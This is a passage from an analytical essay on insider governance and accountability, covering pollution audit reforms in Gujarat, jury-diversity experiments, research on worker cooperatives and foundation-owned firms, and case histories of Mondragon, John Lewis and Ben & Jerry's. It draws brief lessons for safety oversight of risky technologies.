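The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the proportion of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator penalised plants. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases when they found one more than ten times the limit. Better information therefore seems to have changed conduct only where a plant had serious consequences to fear, which supports Bovens's decision to include consequences in his definition of accountability.

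The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure what each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but other things could have changed between the two years. The parts probably also depend on one another. Auditors who were paid a higher fee but not checked could simply keep the extra money. Checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work.

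Every auditor in the experiment was an outsider, including those who filed false reports, so hiring an outsider is not enough to make information independent. Insiders may still control the information by choosing and paying the person who supplies it. The reforms gave outsiders no say over who owned or ran the plants, yet managers still cut pollution because a regulator with real powers began to receive more accurate reports. The first step in the claim about insular governance, insiders choosing the decision-makers, therefore need not lead to the later ones.

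A technology developer that selects and pays its outside evaluators has the same conflict of interest as the plants under the ordinary system. The conflict can be sharper when a regulator relies on the manufacturer's own employees, as the American aviation authority did with Boeing. Assigning auditors randomly and paying them centrally could work in either industry if enough qualified auditors were available. Duflo and colleagues suggest auditors of complex businesses may need assignments longer than a year, since learning how a client works is expensive. They doubt that concern for reputation is enough without regulatory oversight, though they think auditors may guard their reputations more carefully in a market with only a few firms.

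Repeat measurement would be much harder to use for disaster risk. A second team can resample a drainpipe and compare the results within a fortnight, but it cannot check an estimate that a new product has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the same way. If a company made 100 releases, each with an independent 1% risk, there would be a 37% chance that none caused a disaster. If the risk were only 0.1%, the chance would be 90%. A clean record over 100 releases would be weak evidence about which estimate was right.

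Some parts of a safety assessment are easier to check than others. A second team can repeat a test of whether a valve closes or whether a computer system refuses a forbidden command, so the Gujarat method could discourage a company's auditors from inventing those results. It would not show whether the company had chosen the right tests, which may matter more when a technology is new.

### Mixed and like-minded groups

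Organisations usually rely on groups to interpret evidence, however they obtain it. Schneider's theory predicts that these groups' members will become more alike over time. Experiments on group composition can test whether similar people examine evidence less thoroughly, although the best-known studies vary members' race rather than their beliefs about risk.

For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) set up 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Most participants were people on jury duty, and the others answered newspaper advertisements. Fourteen juries were all White, and the other 15 each had four White and two Black members. Every jury watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, then had up to an hour to reach a verdict.

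The mixed juries examined the evidence more thoroughly by several measures. They talked for an average of 51 minutes, compared with 38 in the all-White juries. They discussed 30.5 of the 46 main facts in the case, compared with 25.9, and made 4.1 factual errors, compared with 7.3. White jurors raised more facts and made fewer errors when they sat on a mixed jury, and Black jurors were not the main source of the extra facts.

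Even before anyone had spoken, 34% of the White participants in mixed groups favoured conviction, compared with 51% in all-White groups. Sommers suggests that those in mixed groups may have felt more accountable because they expected to justify their views to the group. He did not measure this directly, and he acknowledges that they may instead have wanted to conform or win approval. The earlier research on audiences makes that alternative plausible, since people shift their views when they think they know what an audience wants to hear.

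The lower number of errors is better evidence of improved judgement than the change in opinions, because the experiment had no correct verdict to compare those opinions with. The experiment also could not show whether mixed juries reached different verdicts, since only one of the 29 juries convicted. Race was directly relevant to the case, so the effect might be smaller for a group reviewing the design of a reactor.

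Sommers describes other experiments that found benefits from mixed groups. In one, White participants who discussed child labour or capital punishment in a group with a Black member later wrote essays with more complex reasoning. In another, mixed groups produced more creative and feasible ideas in a brainstorming task, but White participants enjoyed the task more in all-White groups. The wider research is less favourable, and shows that differences within a group can cause conflict, reduce communication and lead people to drop out. These differences are most likely to harm performance on simple tasks or where members also differ in ability.

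A safety review is a complex task, like those on which mixed groups tend to do well. But the claim depends on whether anyone at the company would question the shared estimate of risk, and a study of racial composition tests that only indirectly. A company could employ people of many backgrounds who all underestimate the same danger, or people of similar backgrounds who disagree about it.

Mock jurors are also strangers who spend an hour together and have no careers to protect. Colleagues may learn to work through their disagreements, and some studies Sommers cites found that the early drawbacks of diversity fade as members get used to one another. But unlike jurors, employees can leave if the conflict becomes too unpleasant. A company that recruits people with different views will therefore keep the benefit only if they stay and continue to speak up.

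## Statistical studies of worker-owned and foundation-owned firms

Statistical studies follow real firms for years, so they can detect slow changes that a two-year experiment would miss. Their main weakness is that nobody assigns owners to firms at random. Most also measure outcomes that matter to insiders, such as jobs, pay and profit, so they test only parts of the claim about insular governance.

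### Survival

If staff control led to bad decisions in general, worker-controlled firms should close sooner than others. Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, tested this with Uruguayan social security records from January 1997 to July 2009. The records covered 29,125 new firms, 223 of them worker-controlled. A firm counted as worker-controlled if it was a registered producer cooperative and started with no more than 20 employees per 100 members.

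In Burdín's study of Uruguayan firms, 40% of the worker-controlled firms closed during the study period, compared with 53% of the conventional ones. Differences in size and tax explain some of that gap. Uruguayan law requires a cooperative to have at least six members, but 84% of the conventional firms started with fewer than six workers, and very small firms close more often. Cooperatives are also exempt from employer payroll tax on their members' wages. After leaving out the smallest firms and adjusting for tax, Burdín found that a worker-controlled firm was still 29% less likely to close at any given time than a comparable conventional firm. If 10% of conventional firms closed each year, about 35 in 100 would remain after ten years, compared with about 48 in 100 worker-controlled firms.

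The survival advantage of worker-controlled firms came from services, where their risk of closure was 46% lower. Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport, and suggests that worker control suits services because they need less physical capital. The result is therefore a poor guide to firms that build reactors or aircraft.

French cooperatives have a smaller survival advantage, if any. Pérotin, in *The Performance of Workers' Cooperatives*, reports that an average of 10% of them closed each year between 1979 and 2002, compared with 11% of conventional firms. If the period ends in 1998, the rate is 11% for both. In an older comparison, Ben-Ner reported a much larger gap, 6.9% for French cooperatives against 10% for conventional firms, but the two figures covered different years.

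Cooperatives do not seem to be less efficient than conventional firms. Pérotin reviews five studies from the United States, Italy and France that compared how much the two kinds of firm produced with the same labour and capital. Four found no significant overall difference, and the results of the fifth varied with the method. This is evidence against the theory that cooperatives have to copy conventional firms because they cannot compete with them, but it does not show how cooperatives treat outsiders.

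### Pay and jobs

John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi compared about 2,000 Italian worker cooperatives with 150,000 conventional workplaces over 13 years. As Pérotin summarises their results, the cooperatives mainly adjusted pay when demand changed, whereas conventional firms adjusted the number of jobs. Ben Craig and Pencavel had found the same pattern in plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest. Pay in the cooperative mills rose and fell almost in proportion to the price of plywood, but employment and hours did not follow it.

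Members' control of a cooperative helps to explain the difference. An employer who asks for a pay cut now and promises a rise later may not keep the promise. Members of a cooperative can accept the cut more safely because they will decide on the rise themselves. Outsiders have no such assurance about a cooperative's promises to them.

The members also seem to carry most of this risk themselves. In Uruguay, cooperatives adjusted their members' pay to changes in prices, but not the pay of non-members. *What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, a summary of research in several countries, reports that worker cooperatives have much narrower pay gaps between executives and other staff than conventional firms. If leaders of cooperatives gather power as Michels predicted, they do not appear to use it mainly to raise their own pay.

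### Replacing members with employees

Ben-Ner's theory predicts that members will gain by replacing retiring colleagues with employees on lower wages. The studies that Pérotin reviews found this kind of degeneration in some countries but not in others:

| Where | What the studies found | Relevant rule or practice |
|---|---|---|
| France | No sign of degeneration | By law, members and employees share labour's part of the profit on the same terms |
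| Uruguay, 1996–2005 | No sign of degeneration | Cooperatives must limit permanent employees to keep their tax advantages |
| Israel | Clear evidence of degeneration | Expensive shares can make it easier to exclude newcomers |
| United States, early cooperatives | Clear evidence of degeneration | Rules varied |
| Estonia, after privatisation | Fewer employees owned shares | Managers excluded new employees from ownership |

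The French rule removes the incentive directly. If the 20 employees in the earlier example received the same share of the profit as members, everyone would again get $100,000, and the members would gain nothing by excluding them.

Evidence from five countries is too limited to show how common degeneration is, but it suggests that degeneration depends heavily on the rules. Legislators wrote those rules in France and Uruguay, so an inward-facing firm can avoid degeneration partly because outside legislators have made it unprofitable.

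These tests count members and employees, so they would miss a cooperative where everyone has a vote but a few managers make all the decisions. They can also miss firms that were never under worker control. Burdín, for example, excluded about a quarter of Uruguay's registered producer cooperatives because they already had too many employees when they started.

Members can also end a cooperative by selling it. Pérotin says this is common where members own shares that rise in value with the company, as at the plywood mills and at British bus companies that their workers bought in the 1990s. French and Italian cooperatives prevent it with an "asset lock", which stops members from dividing the collectively owned capital among themselves. If the cooperative closes, that capital goes to another cooperative, a cooperative institution or a charity.

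### Injuries in plywood and wood-products mills

Grunberg (1986), in *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production*, compared ten cooperative plywood firms with four conventional ones in the Pacific Northwest. The cooperatives had worse accident records, even though workers who run a dangerous plant have a reason to make it safe, since they are the ones who get hurt. Grunberg argued that the difference arose because cooperatives over-reported accidents and conventional firms under-reported them.

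The explanation is plausible, because a worker who fears her manager may hide an injury that a cooperative member would report. Suppose a conventional mill has 100 injuries and records half of them, while a cooperative of the same size has 80 and records 90%. The official figures would be 50 and 72, so the cooperative would appear 44% more dangerous even though it had fewer injuries.

A later study makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to company records. Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg (1996), in *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety*, used reports from 1,285 workers at four kinds of wood-products firm: cooperatives, firms with employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs, in which a trust holds shares for the staff), and conventional firms with and without unions. The cooperatives and ESOP firms did no better than the conventional firms on the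 safety measures, and sometimes did worse. Grunberg and colleagues partly attribute this to the employee-owned firms' precarious finances.

Workers' own reports avoid the problem of managers keeping incomplete records, but cooperative members may still be more willing to mention a minor injury. Deaths and amputations would be a better test because they are hard to hide. If cooperatives reported more minor injuries than other firms but no more severe ones, that would suggest the difference comes from reporting.

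Kardas (1997), in *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety*, questioned some of the study's assumptions and reviewed other findings from Washington state and Canada. More recent American evidence is more favourable to employee ownership. A research brief from the Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing (2024) reports that workplaces with an ESOP tend to have fewer safety incidents, and that injuries and illnesses fall around two years after a firm adopts one. The brief describes this evidence as preliminary, and the evidence concerns ownership rather than control.

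The mills still give reason not to rely on shared danger to keep insiders careful. Members worked at the dangerous saws and presses themselves, but their pay also depended on the price and output of plywood, which may have given them a reason to keep a line running when they should have stopped it. People who live near a dangerous plant bear some of the risk but get none of that income, so they may want more caution than the members do.

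### Workers on the board

Workers who hold a minority of board seats have much less power than workers who control the firm. Their representatives can see board papers, question managers and vote, but the other directors can outvote them. Evidence about cooperatives therefore does not show what a few worker directors would achieve in a conventional company, or vice versa.

Danish law gives employees the right to elect a third of the board of a foundation that owns their company. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that employees used this right at only 21% of the foundations in the study. The proportion of employee representatives on the foundation's board or the company's had no significant relationship with profit, but there were so few representatives that the study could easily have missed an effect.

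Worker directors may matter more in firms that already give staff other forms of control. Pérotin describes research on about 150 British cooperatives in printing, clothing and footwear between 1948 and 1968. There was some evidence that cooperatives with a higher proportion of workers on the board were more productive. This research did not measure whether worker directors raised safety concerns or gave outsiders more information.

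### Foundation ownership and the distance between boards

Foundation-owned firms are a demanding test of the view that leaders need to answer to someone outside the organisation. A typical Danish foundation of this kind controls one company, and its directors choose their own successors. The directors receive fixed pay, averaging about $13,000 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample. A regulator checks that they obey the law and the foundation's charter, but it cannot intervene in business decisions or remove directors merely for running the company badly.

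Foundation-owned companies in Denmark have generally been about as profitable as other companies, and their profits have varied less from year to year, although standard economic theory predicts that such companies will perform poorly. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that they performed somewhat worse financially than similar family firms. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a report of a talk by Thomsen, describes a study of 318 listed firms from 2000 to 2020 in which the foundation-owned firms were more profitable.

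Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, suggest that other stakeholders may have more influence where a firm has no owners. They found that German foundation-owned firms used more labour than comparable firms, which could reflect greater staff influence. But *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that these firms used labour in place of bought-in materials and that their hiring and firing policies were about the same as other firms'. The firms may therefore use more labour because they make more of their products themselves.

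Hansmann and Thomsen asked why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. They collected data on 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and scored each on how far the foundation stood apart from the company it controlled. In an earlier version they called this "managerial distance". A company received one point for each of these features:

| Feature | Condition for one point | Why it might improve oversight |
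|---|---|---|
| Separate boards | No more than two people sit on both boards | Directors are not supervising themselves |
| Private minority owners | Other private investors own some of the company | Investors may complain, or directors may feel responsible to them |
| Listed shares | Minority shares trade on the stock exchange | The share price gives an outside judgement |
| Several companies | The foundation owns more than one company | Directors can compare results |
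| Separate offices | The foundation has a different address | Directors are less caught up in the company's daily work |
| General charitable purpose | The charter commits the foundation to charity in general | Profits serve a further end |

The maximum score was five, because a company's minority shares could not be both private and listed. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, where return on assets is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns. This is a large difference, because the average return was 5%.

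Returns were highest where up to a quarter of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which usually meant one or two people. They were below average where the overlap was greater or where there was none. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep the foundation informed while leaving it independent. The evidence against complete separation is weak, since only 7% of the companies had no shared directors, while 39% had the same board as their foundation.

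Distance may help partly because it makes weak managers easier to replace. Each extra point of distance multiplied the odds of a new chief executive in a given year by 1.6, and the effect appeared stronger when profits were low. But the data did not distinguish dismissals from retirements.

Success might also produce distance between a company and its foundation, for instance because a profitable company can more easily afford a separate office for the foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this with older records for 84 companies. The distance score in 1998 predicted profits in 2003–2008, but high profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score later. This supports their explanation, though a single year's profit is an unreliable measure. When they compared each company with itself over time, the relationship largely disappeared. That is only weak evidence against their explanation, because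 few companies changed their governance during the study.

The distance in this study is mostly between two groups of insiders, since a self-appointed foundation board can be independent of the managers without answering to the public. The results suggest that such a board can supervise a company well when the aim is profit, which it can check in the accounts every year. The results do not show whether distance would also help guardians of a safety mission, for example at OpenAI, where the foundation and company boards overlap. Such guardians have no comparable annual measure of whether they have prevented a disaster.

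### How firms enter and leave the samples

Firms that adopt an unusual form of ownership already differ from other firms. Burdín notes that workers form more cooperatives during recessions, and some cooperatives begin as rescues of failing companies. An entrepreneur is more likely to create an industrial foundation to preserve a successful company than to rescue a failing one. A simple comparison could therefore make worker control look worse than it is and foundation control look better.

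Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that an early advantage explains the Danish results, because the median company in their sample had belonged to a foundation for more than 50 years. They avoid part of the selection problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. They also argue that a foundation's structure often reflected its founder's family and social circle rather than a plan to raise profits.

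Takeovers can also distort the comparison. Foreign buyers often acquire Denmark's most profitable investor-owned companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and the samples, while foundations usually refuse to sell. Suppose eight of ten investor-owned companies earn 5% and the other two earn 15%. Their average is 7%, but it falls to 5% if a buyer takes the best two. An identical group owned by foundations would keep all ten companies and its 7% average, so it would appear more profitable without being better run.

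A study of cooperatives that are open today can be biased in the other direction, since it leaves out those whose mistakes forced them to close and those that members sold or converted. Burdín's study largely avoids this by following firms from the month they opened until they closed. But no firm in it was more than about 12 years old, and the theories of drift describe changes that may take longer.

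### Harm to outsiders

These studies mainly measure survival, pay, jobs, productivity, workers' injuries and profit, rather than pollution or injuries to customers and neighbours. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* comes closer. It reports that foundation-owned firms maintained their sustainability activities during the 2008 financial crisis while many conventional firms cut back. But a company can maintain such activities without reducing the harm it does.

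Denmark's foundation-owned banks, which Hansmann and Thomsen left out of their sample mainly for accounting reasons, are a more direct example of risk to outsiders. A 1988 law allowed cooperative savings banks to become listed companies controlled by foundations. The law required each bank's board to appoint a majority of the foundation's board from among its own members, so the bank's directors were largely supervising themselves. Of the 17 savings banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 crisis after taking excessive risks, and an investigation partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors.

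Many investor-owned banks around the world failed in that crisis too. Without comparable failure rates for both kinds of bank, the Danish cases cannot show that foundation ownership was to blame. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the banks may have failed because they had no admired founder whose legacy the directors felt bound to protect. The Danish parliament nevertheless treated the overlap as a fault, and in 2011 it barred savings banks' boards from appointing a majority of the foundation's directors.

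## Case histories of Mondragon, John Lewis and Ben & Jerry's

A case history can trace a decision from the people who made it to the people it affected, which figures on survival and profit cannot. Worker-members control Mondragon, a trust owns the John Lewis Partnership on behalf of its staff, and at Ben & Jerry's a board that chose its own successors shared power with the consumer-goods multinational Unilever. All three arrangements lasted for decades before outside changes strained them.

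### Mondragon

In 1956, former pupils of a Basque priest, José María Arizmendiarrieta, started a small firm making stoves in northern Spain. It grew into Mondragon, a federation of worker cooperatives that by 2024 had about 70,000 workers and annual sales of around €11bn. Each member of a cooperative has one vote. The members elect the cooperative's board and can also vote to take it out of the federation.

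Tariffs protected the Mondragon cooperatives' home market until Spain joined the European Community in 1986. The cooperatives then faced larger foreign competitors, and many bought or built factories abroad. The members' elected representatives in the Basque Country approved this expansion, but most workers at the new subsidiaries became employees rather than members. This was degeneration by the usual measure. Ben-Ner's theory attributes degeneration to members trying to raise their own incomes, but the main motive here was to compete abroad and protect Basque jobs.

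Fagor Electrodomésticos, the household-appliance maker that grew out of the original firm, expanded in this way. It bought a factory in Poland, and in 2005 it took on heavy debt to buy Brandt, a French manufacturer. Spain's housing market collapsed a few years later, and demand for new cookers and washing machines fell. Workers at the Polish factory went on strike over pay in 2008, but they had no vote in the cooperative that owned it. The other Mondragon cooperatives lent Fagor money for several years. In October 2013 they refused another rescue because they no longer believed the company could recover, and Fagor became insolvent.

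Mondragon found jobs in other cooperatives or early retirement for most of Fagor's members, although they lost the capital they had invested. Employees in France and Poland had to hope for a buyer. Small savers in Spain had bought about €185m of Fagor's subordinated debt, which a failed company repays only after paying its other creditors. Some of these savers protested and went to court.

Worker control may not have caused Fagor's failure, since a conventional company could also have borrowed too much just before a crash. Membership more clearly affected who received help afterwards. The other cooperatives held Fagor to account, because they could question its plans and withhold their money, but they were insiders in the same federation.

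The success of member firms can also strain a federation. In December 2022 the members of Orona, which makes lifts, and Ulma, an industrial group, voted by large majorities to leave Mondragon. Both firms were among its strongest businesses and wanted more autonomy than the federation would allow. Their departure weakened the mutual support between firms, but both remained cooperatives, so their workers kept control.

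Democracy inside Mondragon also came under strain. *Challenging the Degeneration Thesis* (Langmead, 2016) cites interviews in which worker-members said the cooperative spirit had been abandoned and distanced themselves from the formal democratic process. The federation's governing bodies later reviewed its practices. *Worker cooperative 'regeneration'* (Garcia and McLachlan, 2025) reports that other researchers considered the result a recovery because it brought more open decision-making and a target of 30% worker ownership. That is a low standard for recovery in a movement founded on the principle that workers should own their firms.

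### The John Lewis Partnership

The John Lewis Partnership runs British department stores and the Waitrose supermarkets. John Spedan Lewis, the founder's son, placed the business in trust for its staff through settlements in 1929 and 1950. The staff, known as partners, cannot sell the shares, but they receive a bonus when the company can afford one. They elect most of a council, which chooses some of the directors and can vote to remove the chair.

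Online shopping and discount supermarkets had already cut into profits before the pandemic closed the department stores. In 2021 the Partnership withheld the bonus for the first time since 1953.

| Year to January | Profit or loss before tax | Staff bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £517m loss | None |
| 2022 | £26m loss | 3% of pay |
| 2023 | £234m loss | None |
| 2024 | £56m profit | None |
| 2025 | £97m profit | None |

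In March 2023, newspapers reported that the chair, Sharon White, was considering selling a minority stake to raise between £1bn and £2bn, which would have ended full staff ownership. Staff and former executives objected, and in May the council declined to endorse White's performance over the previous year but supported her leadership for the future. The Partnership later dropped the idea. White left in 2024, and Jason Tarry, a former Tesco executive, succeeded her. The recovery was still fragile, and the Partnership lost £88m before tax in the half-year to July 2025.

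The Partnership returned to profit without selling a stake, but it is unclear whether it would have recovered faster with the money. Its structure protected staff ownership from a chair who was willing to reconsider it. However, the Partnership has long described its members' happiness as its ultimate purpose, so the partners who defended that purpose were also defending their own interests. Staff might not defend a safety mission as firmly if it reduced their pay.

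Outsiders had less influence over the store closures. The Partnership announced in 2021 that it would close its Sheffield department store, less than a year after agreeing a new lease with the city council, which owned the building. The council objected, but the store never reopened. An investor-owned retailer might well have made the same decision.

### Shared power at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and built its reputation on ice cream and progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and accepted an unusual board to secure the deal.

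As Fried and Reiter describe it, Ben & Jerry's board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive it appointed. Independent directors held the other nine, elected their own successors and chair, and could lose their seats only if a majority of them requested it. The first independent directors had served on the board before the sale to Unilever.

The agreement divided power by subject. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the essential integrity of the brand. It could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity, and it decided where charitable contributions went. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and every employee ultimately reported to its chief executive. A decision about where to sell ice cream could fall under both the board's powers and Unilever's.

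The two sides avoided an open break for about 20 years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If their account is right, self-appointed directors with no duty to answer to the town protected it from a decision by the owner.

Relations were often tense, and the independent directors sometimes considered suing. Ben & Jerry's also took up political subjects in this period, releasing flavours in support of Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change.

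### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including in West Bank settlements. Around 2014, campaigners began pressing the board to stop those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to distribution in the settlements.

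The company narrowed the licence to "the State of Israel" that October, but Zinger kept selling in the settlements. Israeli law bars sellers from refusing customers because of where they live, so he apparently had little choice. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

Against the independent directors' wishes, the chief executive added to the announcement a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors could decide what the mission required, but they did not control the company's website. The board publicly disowned the statement the same day and accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement, while Unilever said it remained fully committed to its presence in Israel.

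Fried and Reiter argue that the decision went beyond the board's mandate. The governing documents listed 11 priorities, such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to genetically modified ingredients, and described the mission as nonpartisan. But they also referred to injustices in "local, national and international communities" and allowed the mission's objectives to evolve if they stayed consistent with its history. The earlier political flavours also make it harder to treat the mission as limited to farming and charity. Fried disclosed working as an expert witness in a connected arbitration, which is another reason to check the paper's interpretation against the documents it quotes.

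Most of the pressure that followed fell on Unilever. The State Department criticised boycotts of Israel, and Republican senators urged Unilever to reverse the decision. More than 30 American states already had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycotted Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York State's fund said it was selling its $111m stake.

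The financial damage is difficult to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10bn within a very short period, but Unilever also published disappointing results around that time. *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026), an article for Fortune, puts the fall at $20bn to $26bn over the following months and the pension funds' sales at almost $1bn. Unilever was worth about $150bn before the fall, so even $1bn of sales would have been less than 1% of its value. Neither account separates the effect of the boycott from Unilever's other problems.

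Investors could pressure Unilever's managers, however. Nelson Peltz, whose Trian fund buys into companies it considers badly run, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott in late 2021. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September. Jope had faced criticism for other reasons, including a failed attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business.

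The serious consequences that outsiders imposed had therefore fallen on the parent company, which had opposed the decision. The independent directors kept their seats because pension funds and investors had no way to remove them. The board had listened to outside campaigners who shared its chair's concerns, but it gave much less weight to outsiders who disagreed.

### The licence and the lawsuits

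Zinger sued, and Unilever settled with him in June 2022. It transferred the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including use of the Hebrew trademark but not the English one. He was now an owner rather than a licensee, and could sell the ice cream for as long as he wished.

The independent directors sued the following month, arguing that the transfer took away their control of a brand they had a duty to protect. They settled in December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative and to provide $5m in two instalments for human rights and humanitarian groups. Mittal would choose the groups with Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably refuse. A later amendment committed Unilever to spending $2m a year for at least ten years on the almonds or on direct support for the farmers.

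The directors got the opposite of what they wanted on sales in the territories, but they also won money for Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a public stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. How badly the directors failed depends partly on which of these aims one considers.

The settlement soon led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the organisations that Mittal chose for the first payment, and in March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that its refusal was reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, and it later added further claims. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) sets out several of the competing accounts. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) covers the dispute over the board itself. The main disagreements are:

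| Event | The independent directors' or foundation's account | Unilever's or Magnum's account |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked statements on Gaza and President Trump | Unilever censored the company | Unilever denied censorship |
| Departure of the chief executive in 2025 | Unilever removed him for supporting activism | He resigned voluntarily |
| End of funding for the charitable foundation | The owner withheld money when earlier commitments became inconvenient | The trustees resisted basic oversight |
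| Departure of the independent directors | The owner purged the board to take control | The owner applied the governance rules lawfully |

The foundation had been receiving about $5m a year from Ben & Jerry's. In April 2025 Unilever demanded an audit as a condition of further money, and in June it stopped the payments. The dispute supports both sides of the argument about insularity, because an organisation that gives away a company's money should expect questions about where it goes, but an owner in a political dispute with the recipients may use an audit against them.

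### Separation and its aftermath

In March 2024, Unilever announced that it would separate its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Greenfield resigned from his largely ceremonial role in September 2025, saying that the independence promised in 2000 was gone. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever completed the separation in December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake.

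As the separation took effect, Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's to add a retroactive nine-year term limit, which made Mittal and two other independent directors ineligible to stay. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), six of the eight board members had gone by late January, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

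The independent directors and the foundation challenged these changes in the existing lawsuit. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal reports that he held that the merger agreement gave neither the directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules, and two claims over missed payments survived in full.

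The ruling on who can sue showed a weakness in the 2000 agreement. The agreement gave the board broad responsibilities, but the directors could not rely on the courts to enforce all of them on the company's behalf. Guardians who appear secure under a company's charter may therefore depend on the owner's willingness to respect it. The ruling did not settle whether Unilever or Magnum treated the directors fairly.

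Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. Cohen objected that the issue was whether the brand would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). The company replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

Ben & Jerry's has continued its activism. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, a spokesperson pointed to recent campaigns on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and to a post criticising the Trump administration. None of these examples concerned Gaza, one of the main subjects on which the former directors say Unilever silenced them. The brand may therefore still be free to take political positions, but no longer on certain subjects where doing so would embarrass its owner.

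Cohen and Greenfield have since explored employee ownership as a different form of protection. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand* describes an October 2026 proposal to remove the business from Magnum and place it under an employee stock ownership plan. Magnum said the brand was not for sale. Brady's *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (2026) reports that Cohen was still campaigning against the company on 1 December. Employee ownership would remove the conflict with a parent company, but the new owners would also be insiders. If the company made another decision like the one in 2021, the staff would bear more of the cost.

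### Cooperatives that resisted drift

Smaller organisations offer some evidence about how members can keep control. Langmead studied three British cooperatives, whose names here are pseudonyms. Vegetal, a food shop, had seven full-time members, and Wholesome Coop, a vegetarian and vegan wholesaler, had ten. Collective Traders ran local projects in areas such as food, events and low-carbon business. Langmead drew on written accounts and group discussions involving 17 people, and on 18 months of observation at Vegetal and Collective Traders.

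The members treated their written rules as a loose framework and kept revisiting how to balance income with social aims. One member of Vegetal did not want to write "vegetarian" into its objectives, in case a future member thought the shop should sell ethically sourced meat. Langmead at first worried that such loose rules would make degeneration more likely, but concluded that they helped to prevent it. Newcomers could change the cooperative instead of just fitting in, which gave them a reason to take part.

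Langmead's findings support three of the remedies that Cornforth had proposed:

- choosing and introducing new members carefully
- using democratic methods in everyday work as well as at formal meetings
- staying open to criticism and disagreement

Careful selection can still produce the like-mindedness that Schneider predicted, unless members who disagree have real influence over decisions.

Openness also makes drift harder to identify, because if current members can redefine the purpose, almost any change can count as a democratic choice. This may suit a food shop, where a poor choice does little harm and customers can go elsewhere. Members of a firm that runs a reactor could also vote to reinterpret its safety mission, but the people living nearby would need a more fixed commitment.

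Garcia and McLachlan studied a much larger movement, Brazil's Landless Rural Workers' Movement. It grew out of resistance to large corporations taking over land, and includes 160 cooperatives and about 1,900 looser associations. They used participatory action research, in which researchers work with the people they study, and found that the cooperatives resisted degeneration by giving members a direct part in decisions rather than relying mainly on elected representatives.

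Garcia and McLachlan distinguish four elements of what they call regeneration: members must keep democratic control, organise work collaboratively, have equal rights and opportunities, and continue to examine their commitment to cooperative aims. These elements reinforce one another. For example, a vote gives workers little control over a manager if they don't understand the accounts, and helping to prepare the accounts enables them to ask better questions. Occasional consultation may therefore achieve only a partial or token recovery.

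Earlier studies that they review suggest more specific practices. Some cooperatives rotate jobs and the task of chairing meetings, so that everyone learns how the business works. Others fill senior posts only temporarily, or buy back shares to increase the members' stake. Rotation addresses Michels's concern about permanent officials. It is harder where a job takes years of specialist training, but members could still take turns on the committee that questions the specialists.

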